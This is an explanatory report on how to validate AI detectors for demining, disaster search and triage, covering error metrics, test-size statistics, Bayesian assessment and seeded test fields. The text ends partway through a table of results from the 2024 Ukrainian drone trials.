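# Validating AI systems for demining, disaster search and medical triage

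## What must these systems detect, and why are their errors so hard to see?

Validating an AI system means establishing how often, and under what conditions, its output is wrong. This is unusually hard in humanitarian demining, the search for disaster victims and medical triage (sorting casualties by urgency). In each field, the system scans a large amount of mostly irrelevant material and reports a few items for people to act on. If it misses a mine, a trapped survivor or a bleeding patient, someone may die, and often nobody learns that the system might have prevented the death.

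### Three tasks

A demining team suspects that a field beside an abandoned trench line is mined. A pilot on safe ground flies a drone over the field in parallel strips. Software marks eleven objects in several thousand photographs, and an analyst decides which objects a deminer should approach. The software misses one mine, which is made of moulded plastic, no longer than a hand, and half under the grass.

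After an earthquake, a drone with a thermal camera flies over a collapsed district at night. The software draws boxes around warm shapes, some of which are people and some dogs, and the rescue coordinator sends the two available crews to those boxes. The camera can't record any heat from a woman under a concrete slab, so the software doesn't mark her location.

An explosion injures forty people, and there are six medics to treat them. A program estimates breathing, bleeding and movement from video and ranks the casualties. The medics start at the top of the list. One man is sitting up and talking but has internal bleeding, and the program ranks him near the bottom.

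### Casualties, contamination and the use of AI in Ukraine

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes a worldwide count of casualties each year in Landmine Monitor, whose latest edition appeared on 24 November 2026. A summary by the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. About 84% of the victims were civilians and half were children. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured, which add up to 44 fewer than MAG's total.

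In June, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar and 275 in Ukraine. In November, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. Because Myanmar's figure more than doubled, it is best read as a minimum. The totals also cover accidents on both surveyed and unsurveyed contaminated land, so they indicate the size of the hazard but cannot be used as an error rate for any detector.

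At least 65 states and other areas have suspected or confirmed antipersonnel mines. In Ukraine, about 132,076 km², almost a quarter of the country, was at risk of contamination in February 2026, and more than 41,924 km² had returned to safe use, according to a factsheet on ReliefWeb's *Landmines* (2026) page. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) notes that many suspected areas in Ukraine turn out to hold little or no ordnance, and cites an estimate that releasing all the land in question would take around 80 years. Much of AI's appeal is that a method that could quickly separate the dangerous fields from the harmless ones would save decades.

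Ukrainian operators already use AI alongside older methods. The Star's *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (30 April 2026) described one deminer steering an excavator by joystick while another searched for an antipersonnel mine by hand in the woods nearby. The HALO Trust, a British clearance charity, trains software to find ordnance in drone photographs. Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) reported that Norwegian People's Aid has run an 18-month field study of such software. But in July 2026 Ukraine's standards and law still had no procedure for validating or accrediting AI-driven systems, according to people in the sector cited by Mine Action Review, and a deminer still had to verify land, by hand or with a machine, before its final release.

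### Hits, misses and false alarms

Scoring a detector means comparing its output with ground truth, the independently known facts: where the mines lay, who was under the rubble, how severe each injury was. Ground truth can contain errors. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, re-examined a public collection of low-altitude photographs of replica mines and found missing labels, false labels and, in one part of the data, two mine types with their code numbers swapped. Correcting the swap raised the average score of one family of detectors on that part by about 25 percentage points, although the detectors' predictions had not changed.

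A small example introduces the remaining terms. Deminers worldwide cleared 163 km² in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), or roughly one mine per 1,400 square metres. Suppose a drone surveys 14 hectares containing 100 mines, which matches that density, and an evaluator divides the area into 140,000 squares of one square metre each. The results in this table are invented.

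| | Mine in the square | No mine in the square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a mine | 80 hits | 720 false alarms | 800 |
| System reports nothing | 20 misses | 139,180 correct silences | 139,200 |
| Total | 100 | 139,900 | 140,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a real target that the system fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report where there is no target. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reported, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of reports that were right, here 80 of 800, or 0.10.

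Probability of detection is the chance that, under stated conditions, a system will report a target that is present. The recall measured in a test is an estimate of this probability. The conditions matter because they determine which mines count. An ordinary colour camera records only what lies on the surface, so a trial with only visible mines can produce a high recall and give no information about buried ones.

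Overall accuracy, the share of all squares on which the system was right, is 99.5% in the example. A system that never reported anything would reach 99.9% and find no mines. Accuracy also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the ground. With squares of ten centimetres a side, the same detector making the same 740 errors would have an accuracy of 99.995%. Recall and the number of false alarms per hectare, about 51, would stay the same, so together they are more useful measures.

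Rarity also affects precision. If the same 14 hectares held ten mines instead of 100, a system with the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about 728 reports, of which 8, or about one in ninety, would be correct. Precision measured in a densely seeded trial is therefore a poor guide to precision in a field where mines are sparse.

Public statements about these systems often don't specify whether a figure is recall or precision. HALO's image analysis near Kyiv achieves "around 70% accuracy", according to Kiprinform's *HALO Trust uses AI and remote machinery to speed up demining efforts*. The software misses three mines in ten if that figure is recall, but if it is precision, three reports in ten are false and the number of missed mines is unknown. Lekhak and colleagues report that their strongest detector, trained on Italian photographs, had a recall of 0.675 on photographs from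 the United States, which means it missed about a third of the labelled mines.

### Errors of perception and errors of action

All of these counts describe perception, but harm also depends on what people and machines do next. A ground robot may map a mine correctly and still drive onto it because its estimate of its own position is off by half a metre. A triage program may rank a patient first when no medic is free to treat her. A robot that misses a mine may also happen to drive past it safely. A test on photographs can measure missed mines, but it gives no evidence about steering, staffing or the choice of procedure.

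New munitions make it harder to act safely on a correct report. *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) describes the POM-3, an antipersonnel mine with a seismic probe that responds to movement, and old TM-62M anti-vehicle mines with new programmable fuses. Such devices may explode in response to proximity, a magnetic change or disturbance, either at once or after a delay. Deminers have traditionally moved a suspect object from a distance as a precaution, but an object that does not explode when moved may still be live. Even if software correctly labels a mine as a TM-62M, a team that treats it as the familiar version may die.

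### Land release, from survey to handover

Land release is the process of surveying land suspected of containing explosive ordnance, clearing it where necessary and returning it to use. It begins with non-technical survey, which the 2026 international standard calls non-intrusive work. Surveyors interview residents, read records and look for visible evidence without entering the suspected ground. They record a confirmed hazardous area where they find direct evidence of explosive ordnance, and a suspected hazardous area where the evidence is only indirect. If the evidence does not hold up, for instance because farmers have been working the field, the authorities can cancel the area without searching the ground.

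Technical survey comes next, where needed. Teams enter the area with detectors, dogs or machines to find where the contamination begins and ends, and the authorities "reduce" the area by excluding the part found free of it. Deminers then clear the rest, searching to a required depth (15 cm in Ukraine) and removing or destroying what they find. Inspectors check part of the work. Ukraine's plan for 2026 provides for almost 96 km² of clearance and for quality control over nearly 21 km². At handover, the land goes back to its users. The standard for release is "all reasonable effort", a level of work after which the authorities may release land without proof that it is free of mines. The remaining risk is called residual risk.

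Land release in Ukraine depends heavily on the early stages. In 2025 the country released 150.75 km² of land recorded as possibly containing cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets. According to national data in Mine Action Review, the authorities cancelled 98.39 km² of this, nearly two thirds, on evidence alone after non-technical survey. They reduced another 10.96 km² after technical survey and counted 41.4 km² as cleared.

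Drone images are used mostly as survey evidence. Analysts search them for craters, disturbed soil and old fighting positions as well as ordnance. A false alarm at this stage sends a clearance team to harmless ground. A miss may do no damage in an area that deminers will clear anyway, but it is far more serious if it helps to cancel an area, because no later stage will correct it.

Missed hazards therefore matter more when people use AI to rule out danger than when they use it to point danger out. Global Issues' *Deminers race to keep up with military technology* (2026) includes the idea that AI and sensors could determine whether a field is free of mines, after which heavy rollers would cross it to convince sceptical farmers. A system that points out mines is useful even at modest recall, because it warns deminers about each mine it finds. Ruling out a field requires confidence that the system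 hasn't missed any mines.

### Scarce examples and hidden misses

Estimating recall requires many real targets in known positions, which are hard to get. Lekhak and colleagues explain that safety, access and security constraints limit photography of real mines, so researchers rely on inert mines, replicas and 3D-printed copies. Ukraine has barred non-governmental operators from working within 20 km of the front line since 2023, and the vast majority of the country's contamination lies in the front-line zone. The government also withholds some data on its military demining units as sensitive. Hewitson and Timtchenko point out that the newest pairings of munition and fuse are mostly confined to contested ground, where humanitarian agencies have not yet encountered them. Developers who lack examples of these pairings cannot train detectors on them.

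UNDP's *AI for demining* describes a two-day hackathon in Ukraine where about 50 participants worked with some 30,000 field photographs from HALO and the Ukrainian company UADamage. The number of photographs is a poor guide to the number of mines, because one mine can appear in dozens of overlapping frames and many frames show only soil, scrap metal and plants. Data are also scarce for disaster search and triage, because crews in a collapsed city seldom have time to record where every victim lay, and medical confidentiality restricts the sharing of patient records.

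Even daily use on real ground reveals a system's errors unevenly. A deminer who walks to a reported object and digs up a tin can has discovered a false alarm, but nobody checks the places that the system did not report. In the table above, a team that investigates all 800 reports will learn that 80 were right and 720 wrong, and can calculate precision exactly. The 20 misses stay mixed in with 139,180 empty squares, so the team cannot calculate recall. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. After a year of use, a detector can look well understood even though its field records contain almost nothing about its misses.

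The same imbalance appears in Ukraine's national figures. Of the 41.4 km² that Ukraine cleared as possible cluster-munition land in 2025, 38.4 km² contained no cluster munitions. Searching it still had some value, since the land could have held other ordnance. The authorities know the 38.4 km² figure because deminers searched the ground. They have no equivalent check on the 98.39 km² they cancelled, because nobody searches cancelled land.

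An accident may eventually reveal a device that was missed, but this can take a long time. Explosives in old munitions do not expire, and ordnance from the Second World War still causes incidents in Ukraine. The Institute for Security Studies and ICRC's *New technologies to address explosive hazards in Africa* (2025) states that many accidents go unreported, so the real casualty figure is likely to be significantly higher than the recorded one. Investigators who learn of an explosion on released land must still determine whether the survey missed the device or the device arrived later. This may be impossible in Ukraine, where drones now drop mines and bomblets on land that teams have already assessed.

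A rescue crew that climbs to a warm shape and finds a dog knows within minutes that the report was false. If the software misses a survivor, she may be found dead days later, with no way to tell whether she was alive when the drone passed. In triage, medics first examine the casualties ranked most urgent, so they quickly recognise over-triage, which means ranking a casualty as more urgent than he is. A casualty ranked too low waits unexamined, and if he dies, his injuries alone may seem to explain the death.

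## How many error-free tests does it take to show that misses are rare?

A detector that misses one mine in twenty would still find all 27 inert mines in a trial about a quarter of the time. Measured recall of 100% therefore puts an upper limit on the miss rate but doesn't show that it is zero. That limit depends on how many targets the trial used and how much those targets had in common.

### The limit after a perfect score

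Let p be the probability that the detector misses a target. Assume for now that p is the same for every target and that the result on one target has no bearing on the next. The detector finds a single target with probability 1 − p, and n targets in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

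Higher miss rates would make the perfect score even less likely, so the evaluator rules them out. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons with more than 30 patients who want to judge the risk of a complication they have never seen.

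| Targets, all found | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 748 | 0.40% | 0.40% |

A detector that finds all 27 targets in a trial could therefore still leave ten mines behind in a field of 100. A trial needs at least 748 targets to support a detection rate of 99.6%, a figure with a long history in mine clearance.

The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular detector is good. A detector that misses 10.5% of mines has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 27 targets. If its manufacturer ran twenty such trials, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 64%, and a buyer who saw only that trial would be badly misled. Evaluators therefore need to know how many trials the manufacturer ran, as well as the best result.

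Good detectors can also fail a zero-miss test. One with a true miss rate of 0.2%, half of what the 99.6% requirement permits, would get through 748 targets without a miss only 22% of the time. Test planners can make the test fairer by allowing one miss, which raises the number of targets needed to 1,185.

The same reasoning gives a limit when misses occur. Suppose a detector misses one target in 25, an observed miss rate of 4%. The evaluator now looks for the value of p at which a result this good, meaning no misses or one, would have a probability of 5%:

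(1 − p)^25 + 25p(1 − p)^24 = 0.05

The solution is about 17.6%. Statisticians call this an exact limit because it comes directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of misses in a fixed number of independent trials. Some reports instead give a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and its upper end here is 20.4%. The textbook method of adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a range from −3.7%, which is impossible, to 11.7%, which is far too low. That method fails completely when there are no misses, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

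### Why 300 targets may count as 107

The calculation so far assumes that each target is an independent test. Suppose a team plants 300 copies of one plastic mine in a single sandy plot and flies over them at noon. The mines share the same soil, moisture, vegetation and light, so if the detector can find one, it can probably find nearly all of them. The trial also doesn't test the detector on wet clay, in long shadows or with a metal mine. Tests are even less independent when they are overlapping photographs of a single mine.

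The intra-cluster correlation measures how similar the detector's results are for targets in the same plot. It is 0 when results within a plot are no more alike than results from different plots, and 1 when the detector always finds either every target in a plot or none. For clusters of m targets with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of targets divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 plots of ten targets and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 300 targets provide as much information as about 107 independent ones. If the detector finds every target, the upper limit on its miss rate is therefore about 2.8% rather than 1%.

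Adding targets to the same plots helps very little. At this correlation, 30 plots can never provide more information than 150 independent targets, however many mines they contain. Supporting a detection rate of 99.6% with ten targets per plot would take about 2,100 targets in 210 plots. A team with a fixed budget therefore learns more by planting a few mines in each of many plots.

The conversion is approximate, because the correlation alone does not determine the chance of a perfect score. If each plot has its own miss rate and those rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying proportions, the limit for the 300 targets is 1.8%. The evaluator also cannot estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because the estimate depends on how misses cluster. The value has to come from earlier trials in which the detector missed targets.

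Failures of ordinary software also cluster, for reasons that Salako and Zhao (2022) review in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Inputs that trigger a fault are often close together, so a system that enters such a region keeps failing until its surroundings change. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, which makes another failure more likely. Similarly, a drone that flies from short grass into tall reeds may miss every mine until it leaves the reeds.

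### From finding targets to acting safely

A detector has one chance to fail for each target, but a robot driving across a minefield can fail at any moment, so engineers state its reliability per hour or per kilometre. By the same arithmetic, showing with 95% confidence that a robot makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without such an error, or nearly three and a half years of continuous work by one machine.

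Self-driving cars are the best-known example. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to cover that distance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) restates the simplest case. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to support the claim that it is at least as safe.

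Aviation sets far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

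The two NASA researchers also examined whether developers could save time by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as developers removed six bugs. If that trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs take increasingly long to find because common faults show up first.

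A detection requirement of 99.6% permits one miss in 250 targets, so it is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test cases quickly. With one input a month in service and a tenth of a second per test, even their billion-to-one target would take only 16 days to test. For software that searches photographs, the scarce supply of mines in known positions, under varied conditions, still limits the size of the test, even though a computer can process a season's images overnight.

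Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed a similar shift in software testing generally. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now about the test equipment and how to judge whether each answer was right. In a zero-miss trial with 748 mines, a single wrong entry in the ground truth can determine the result. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing has a fixed numerical limit. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the strength of the claim and the evidence that is practical to collect.

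### What prior evidence can save

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) applies Bayesian inference to the problem, combining test results with a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate was before the test. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and the system runs for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). For this observer, a robot with 1,000 accident-free hours has an even chance of completing another 1,000 without an accident, but only one chance in eleven of completing another 10,000.

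To do much better, the observer has to start with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence. A developer's good record provides less evidence than one might expect. If nine out of nine earlier products met their requirements, the same kind of calculation gives the tenth a 10/11, or 91%, probability of meeting them, assuming all ten are alike in the ways that matter.

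Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets an assessor use such beliefs without claiming more than the evidence supports. A full prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend that much detail. The assessor instead states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal. Many priors are consistent with this belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

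Write θ for the assessor's initial confidence, ε for the engineering goal and p for the less demanding limit that the assessor wants to establish. When the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. After n trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

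Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars, assuming an engineering goal of 100 times the safety of human drivers. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million.

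The formula also applies to missed mines. In this invented case, the assessor wants 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.4%, and the developer's goal was 0.04%. The calculation for one miss also needs a lowest credible miss rate, here 0.01%.

| Starting point | Targets needed with no misses | Targets needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| No prior evidence (classical limit) | 748 | 1,185 |
| 90% confident that the detector meets the goal | 208 | 1,137 |
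| 50% confident | 817 | 1,699 |
| 10% confident | 1,426 | 2,261 |

The classical and Bayesian rows use different meanings of confidence, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Strong prior evidence reduces the number of test targets needed by 540 if the detector finds everything, but a single miss removes nearly all of that reduction. A miss is very unlikely if the detector is as good as the assessor believed, so it is strong evidence against that belief. A lower assumed floor would make the miss even more damaging.

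The method does not correct a wrong prior. Suppose the assessor claims 90% confidence before testing when the evidence justifies only 50%. After 208 targets and no misses, the formula gives 95%, but the correct figure is only 68%. If the evidence justifies only 10%, the correct figure is 19%. The danger comes mainly from detectors slightly worse than the requirement, because a much worse one, such as one that misses 5% of mines, would almost never find 208 in a row.

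The source of the initial confidence therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the trial. Zhao and colleagues expect it to come largely from safety subsystems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, such as a device that brings the car to a safe stop. A demining robot could have a similar device, but a neural network that labels photographs has no simple backup that can find the mines it misses, so an assessor has much less reason to start at 90% confidence.

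Some statisticians object to the emphasis on caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than conservative, which means putting all the available information into the prior and reporting the full range of uncertainty afterwards. Upper limits can cause trouble when people use them in later calculations. A planner who treats an upper limit of 10.5% as the expected miss rate may send crews to search a field again when they would save more lives elsewhere. The objection is sound for decisions about where to send crews. For decisions about whether to accept a new detector, the conservative method seems to me the safer default, but only if its inputs are open to challenge, because the prior evidence often comes from the developer who wants approval.

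### Recent results on conservative inference

Even a prior that looks neutral can greatly reduce the number of error-free tests required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the claim requires 4,602 tasks without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure probability and assumed the worst case within each range. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 tasks. Under some sets of starting beliefs, one failure made the claim impossible to support, however many successes followed.

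Salako and Muhammad's next paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), dealt with systems that can make two kinds of error. It compared assessors who know whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm with assessors who know only the total number of failures. Knowing the type makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can matter enormously after just one. In one example, the assessor who knew the type of failure needed about ten trillion further successes to regain the original confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor who did not. With weaker prior evidence, the better-informed assessor could never regain it.

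Ignoring the type of error can thus make an assessment too optimistic even when the method is conservative. The paper's remedy is to calculate the result for every possible split between misses and false alarms and accept the worst result. Demining operators can avoid the problem by recording misses and false alarms separately from the start.

Salako and Zhao found that, when test results may not be independent, favourable results will eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the system unless that confidence was high enough at the start. The 2026 paper contains an example in which any doubt about independence makes the justified confidence rise at first and then fall towards zero as successes accumulate. A very long run without errors may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout. For a mine detector, it is therefore more practical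 to vary the ground, the season and the targets than to extend the same run.

### Updates, repairs and new places

Without prior evidence, even a perfect score on 27 targets cannot show with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below 10.5%. A better detector is more likely to get a perfect score, but the score supports the same limit whichever detector achieved it. An assessor who makes a stronger claim from the same trial is relying on prior evidence and should be able to say what it is.

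The limit applies to future work only if the trial targets represent those the detector will meet and the detector stays as it was during the trial. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a product's reliability is specific to the environment in which it is used. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in surroundings. Retraining a detector on new photographs, changing its alarm threshold or moving it to different soil can all alter the miss rate.

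Repairs raise the same problem. If a detector misses target 700 of 748, its developer may want to retrain it and restart the trial from zero. But the repair may have introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper bound. Littlewood and Wright proposed a more cautious rule in 1997, which counts both the failure and the earlier successes and assumes that the repair changed nothing. By the classical calculation, the trial would then continue to a total of 1,185 targets, with no further misses allowed.

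Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a self-driving car needs when its makers want to operate it in a new city. In their example, the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to support the safety claim there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, well over twice the original requirement, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the car's performance in the first city and does not automatically carry over to the second.

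## What can a test field with planted mines show?

To count how many mines a system misses, evaluators need to know where the mines are. In a seeded test field, the organisers plant inert mines or replicas, record where each one is, and send a detector, machine, dog or drone over the ground. The results apply elsewhere only to the extent that the mines, soil and scrap resemble what a clearance team will meet. Deminers worked on the problem of making tests realistic for decades before image-recognition software arrived, and much of what they learned from testing metal detectors, machines and dogs applies to AI.

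### Metal detectors

The European standards committee CEN set out a method for testing hand-held metal detectors in *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003), also known as workshop agreement CWA 14747. A workshop agreement records a consensus among the people who took part and is not an official European standard. CEN intended this one mainly for detectors already on the market, and let manufacturers, laboratories and demining groups choose the tests that suited them. The Estonian standards catalogue lists it as withdrawn since 2016, while the British catalogue still lists it as current.

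Testers distinguish three causes when a metal detector misses a target. The device may lack the capability to detect it. Testers measure this capability by moving a target away from the search head, in air or in prepared soil, until the signal disappears. Field conditions may also prevent a capable device from detecting a mine. For example, some soils contain magnetic minerals that produce their own signal, and an operator who turns down the sensitivity to silence it also loses the mines with the faintest signals. Finally, the operator may sweep too fast, leave gaps between sweeps or ignore a weak tone. In a blind trial, where operators do not know where the targets are, all three causes affect the score, so separate tests are needed to find out which one was responsible.

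Soil was important enough that a second part of the agreement covers it. CEN's *Humanitarian mine action* (2008) gave field operators simple procedures for assessing how soil affects metal detectors and dual sensors, which combine a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. It also described signs of difficult ground that operators could look for before starting work.

The same division applies to AI on a drone. The capability is what the camera and software can do together, the field conditions include long grass and low sun, and the human factors include a pilot who flies too high and an analyst who dismisses a correct report. A test on a collection of good photographs leaves out the human factors and covers only the field conditions in which the photographs were taken.

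### Demining machines

A flail or tiller drives through suspect ground and detonates or breaks the mines in its path, so a test of such a machine measures how well it destroys mines, not how well it detects them. CEN's *Test and evaluation of demining machines* (2009), workshop agreement CWA 15044, prescribes a lane each of gravel, sand and topsoil. The testers loosen each soil and compact it to a set density before every run. In each soil, they plant 50 targets flush with the surface, 50 at a depth of 10 cm and 50 at the greatest depth the manufacturer claims, for a total of 450. They use a predefined pattern or a random generator to choose the positions, because people don't succeed in placing targets randomly themselves.

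After each run the testers recover the targets and sort them into four groups: detonated, broken and unable to function, damaged but still able to explode, and untouched. The third group matters most to the deminers who follow the machine, since a mine that looks broken may still be live. If the testers can't find some targets, they have to report how many are missing and whether they counted them as live. Drone trials need a similar rule for planted mines that nobody can score, such as one that a bush has covered since the organisers recorded its position.

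In CEN's worked example, a machine clears 45 of 50 targets. At 95% confidence, its true performance in those conditions lies between 78% and 97%, and a second machine that clears 43 is not significantly worse. Even clearing all 50 would give a lower limit of only about 93% by the same method. The agreement sets no pass mark, so a national authority must decide whether such a range is good enough.

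Testing machines in prepared lanes makes them comparable, but CEN warns that the results may not hold in the field. It therefore describes a separate acceptance test, based on Croatian practice, that national authorities may adapt. The machine first runs over 20 antipersonnel mines and, if it is heavy enough, five anti-tank mines. It then works in a real suspected area of three to eight hectares, depending on its weight. Deminers then search the same ground with prodders, metal detectors or dogs to find what the machine left behind. This last search is expensive, but it shows what the machine misses on ground where the testers did not plant the mines.

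An operator who plans to modify the machine or its operating procedure must inform the certifying organisation, which may require all or part of the evaluation to be repeated. CEN also suggests remeasuring the digging depth when a machine moves to very different soil. Retraining an AI detector is a comparable modification.

### Dogs and rats

Mine-detecting animals are the closest precedent for AI, because nobody can look inside a dog or a rat to see how it decides. *In Dogs We Trust?*, a history of mine-detection dogs, describes early experiments meant to show that the dogs worked by smell. The experimenters first put strong odours such as aniseed into the wells that held the mines, expecting the dogs to fail. Some dogs did worse with one odour and ignored another, and the same dog could react differently on different occasions. The experimenters then hid lumps of breezeblock in wells built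 from the same blocks, where there should have been no distinctive smell, and the dogs still found them. Defenders of the smell theory replied that the artificial set-up had introduced something new for the dogs to notice. Any detector that does well on a test field for reasons its makers can't explain may likewise be responding to something the test introduced.

A blind test measures what a mine detection dog finds on the day, but the dog may be ill, bored or distracted the next morning. The Lebanon Mine Action Center's *Guide for the use of Mine Detection Dogs (MDD)* (2023) is too pessimistic about such tests when it says that a machine's performance can be assessed objectively but an animal's cannot, because too many uncontrollable variables influence it. A neural network normally gives the same output for the same image, but small changes in the image can alter the output in ways that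 nobody can predict from the network's design, so, as with a dog, only testing reveals what it misses.

*A Guide to the International Mine Action Standards 2010* (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, 2009) summarises the international test for dogs and their handlers. Each team searches at least 400 m², usually divided into boxes ten metres square, with five to seven targets buried in unpredictable positions at least three metres apart. A qualified test manager oversees the search, and the demining organisations must be able to regard the manager as impartial. Only a few people, none from the organisations being tested, prepare the boxes, and access to the records of the target positions is restricted.

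APOPO, a charity best known for training rats to smell explosives, also trains dogs for technical survey in Cambodia. APOPO says that to be accredited there in 2025, each team had to search four such boxes, which might contain hidden targets. This uncertainty is useful because a handler who knows that a mine is present may keep encouraging the dog until it sits to signal a find.

| Test | Targets | Pass mark | Later checks |
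|---|---|---|---|
| Demining machine (CEN) | 50 at each of three depths in three soils | None; result given with a 95% interval | Possible retest after changes to the machine or procedure |
| Dog and handler, international standard (GICHD) | 5–7 in at least 400 m² | Every target found, within 1 m; no more than two false indications in a box | Health and capability check every working day |
| Dog and handler, Cambodia (APOPO) | Four boxes of 100 m² that may contain targets | Indications within 1.25 m; no more than one false indication in a box | Two-week refresher course for experienced dogs |

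The test can remove poor dogs, but five to seven targets are too few to establish that a dog is reliable. A dog that misses one mine in ten has a 48% chance of finding all seven, and a perfect score on seven is compatible with a miss rate of up to 35% at the confidence level used earlier. The allowance of two false indications per 100 m² box is also generous, since it amounts to 200 per hectare.

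Lebanon's rules add precautions that do not depend on the accreditation test. A dog that arrives already trained spends at least a month getting used to the local weather, vegetation and ordnance before taking that test, and every working day begins with a detection test. Two dogs search any area that a team intends to declare free of explosives, each in a different pattern so that the second can't follow the first. The search counts only if the second dog's handler is confident enough to walk on the ground. This rule uses the handler's knowledge of how the dog worked that day, which an accreditation score doesn't include, but a confident handler can still be wrong.

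Certification tests can also overstate how well dogs perform in realistic searches. *Explosive detection canines in the field* compared the scores of 56 dog-and-handler teams in a standard certification test and in realistic search scenarios. At one of three sites, 19 teams did significantly better in the certification test than in the scenarios, while scores at the other two sites did not differ significantly. The teams at the best-performing site also had the highest rate of false alerts, 15% in the scenarios and 13% in the certification test. A team that alerts more readily will usually find more targets, so comparing hits alone would have favoured it. Developers can produce the same effect in an AI detector by lowering its alarm threshold.

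### The Ukrainian drone trials of May 2024

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) examined these questions for drones in May 2024, when it tested seven organisations' systems on a range in central Ukraine. Crowther and Shepel describe the two test areas in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems*. The first covered 1.44 hectares and imitated a confirmed hazardous area, with trench lines, varied vegetation and 27 items, including mines and submunitions, on and under the surface. The second covered 5.75 hectares and contained only six items, to imitate a suspected hazardous area with little contamination. All the items were real munitions without explosive. The teams could first calibrate their equipment on four more items in a separate area, and each team then had two days to scan both test areas.

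Every team used ordinary cameras. Three added magnetometers, which measure how iron objects disturb the Earth's magnetic field. Four used multispectral cameras, including infrared, and one used a sensor that induces electric currents in buried metal. The teams also used different combinations of AI and human analysis, so the trial scored whole systems rather than software alone.

Crowther and Shepel give the results for the first area as percentages. These are consistent with a set of 14 metal and 13 plastic items, 18 of them on the surface and nine buried, so readers can work out approximate counts for the two best teams.

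| Team | Metal (14) | Plastic (13) | Surface (18) | Buried (9) | Total (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
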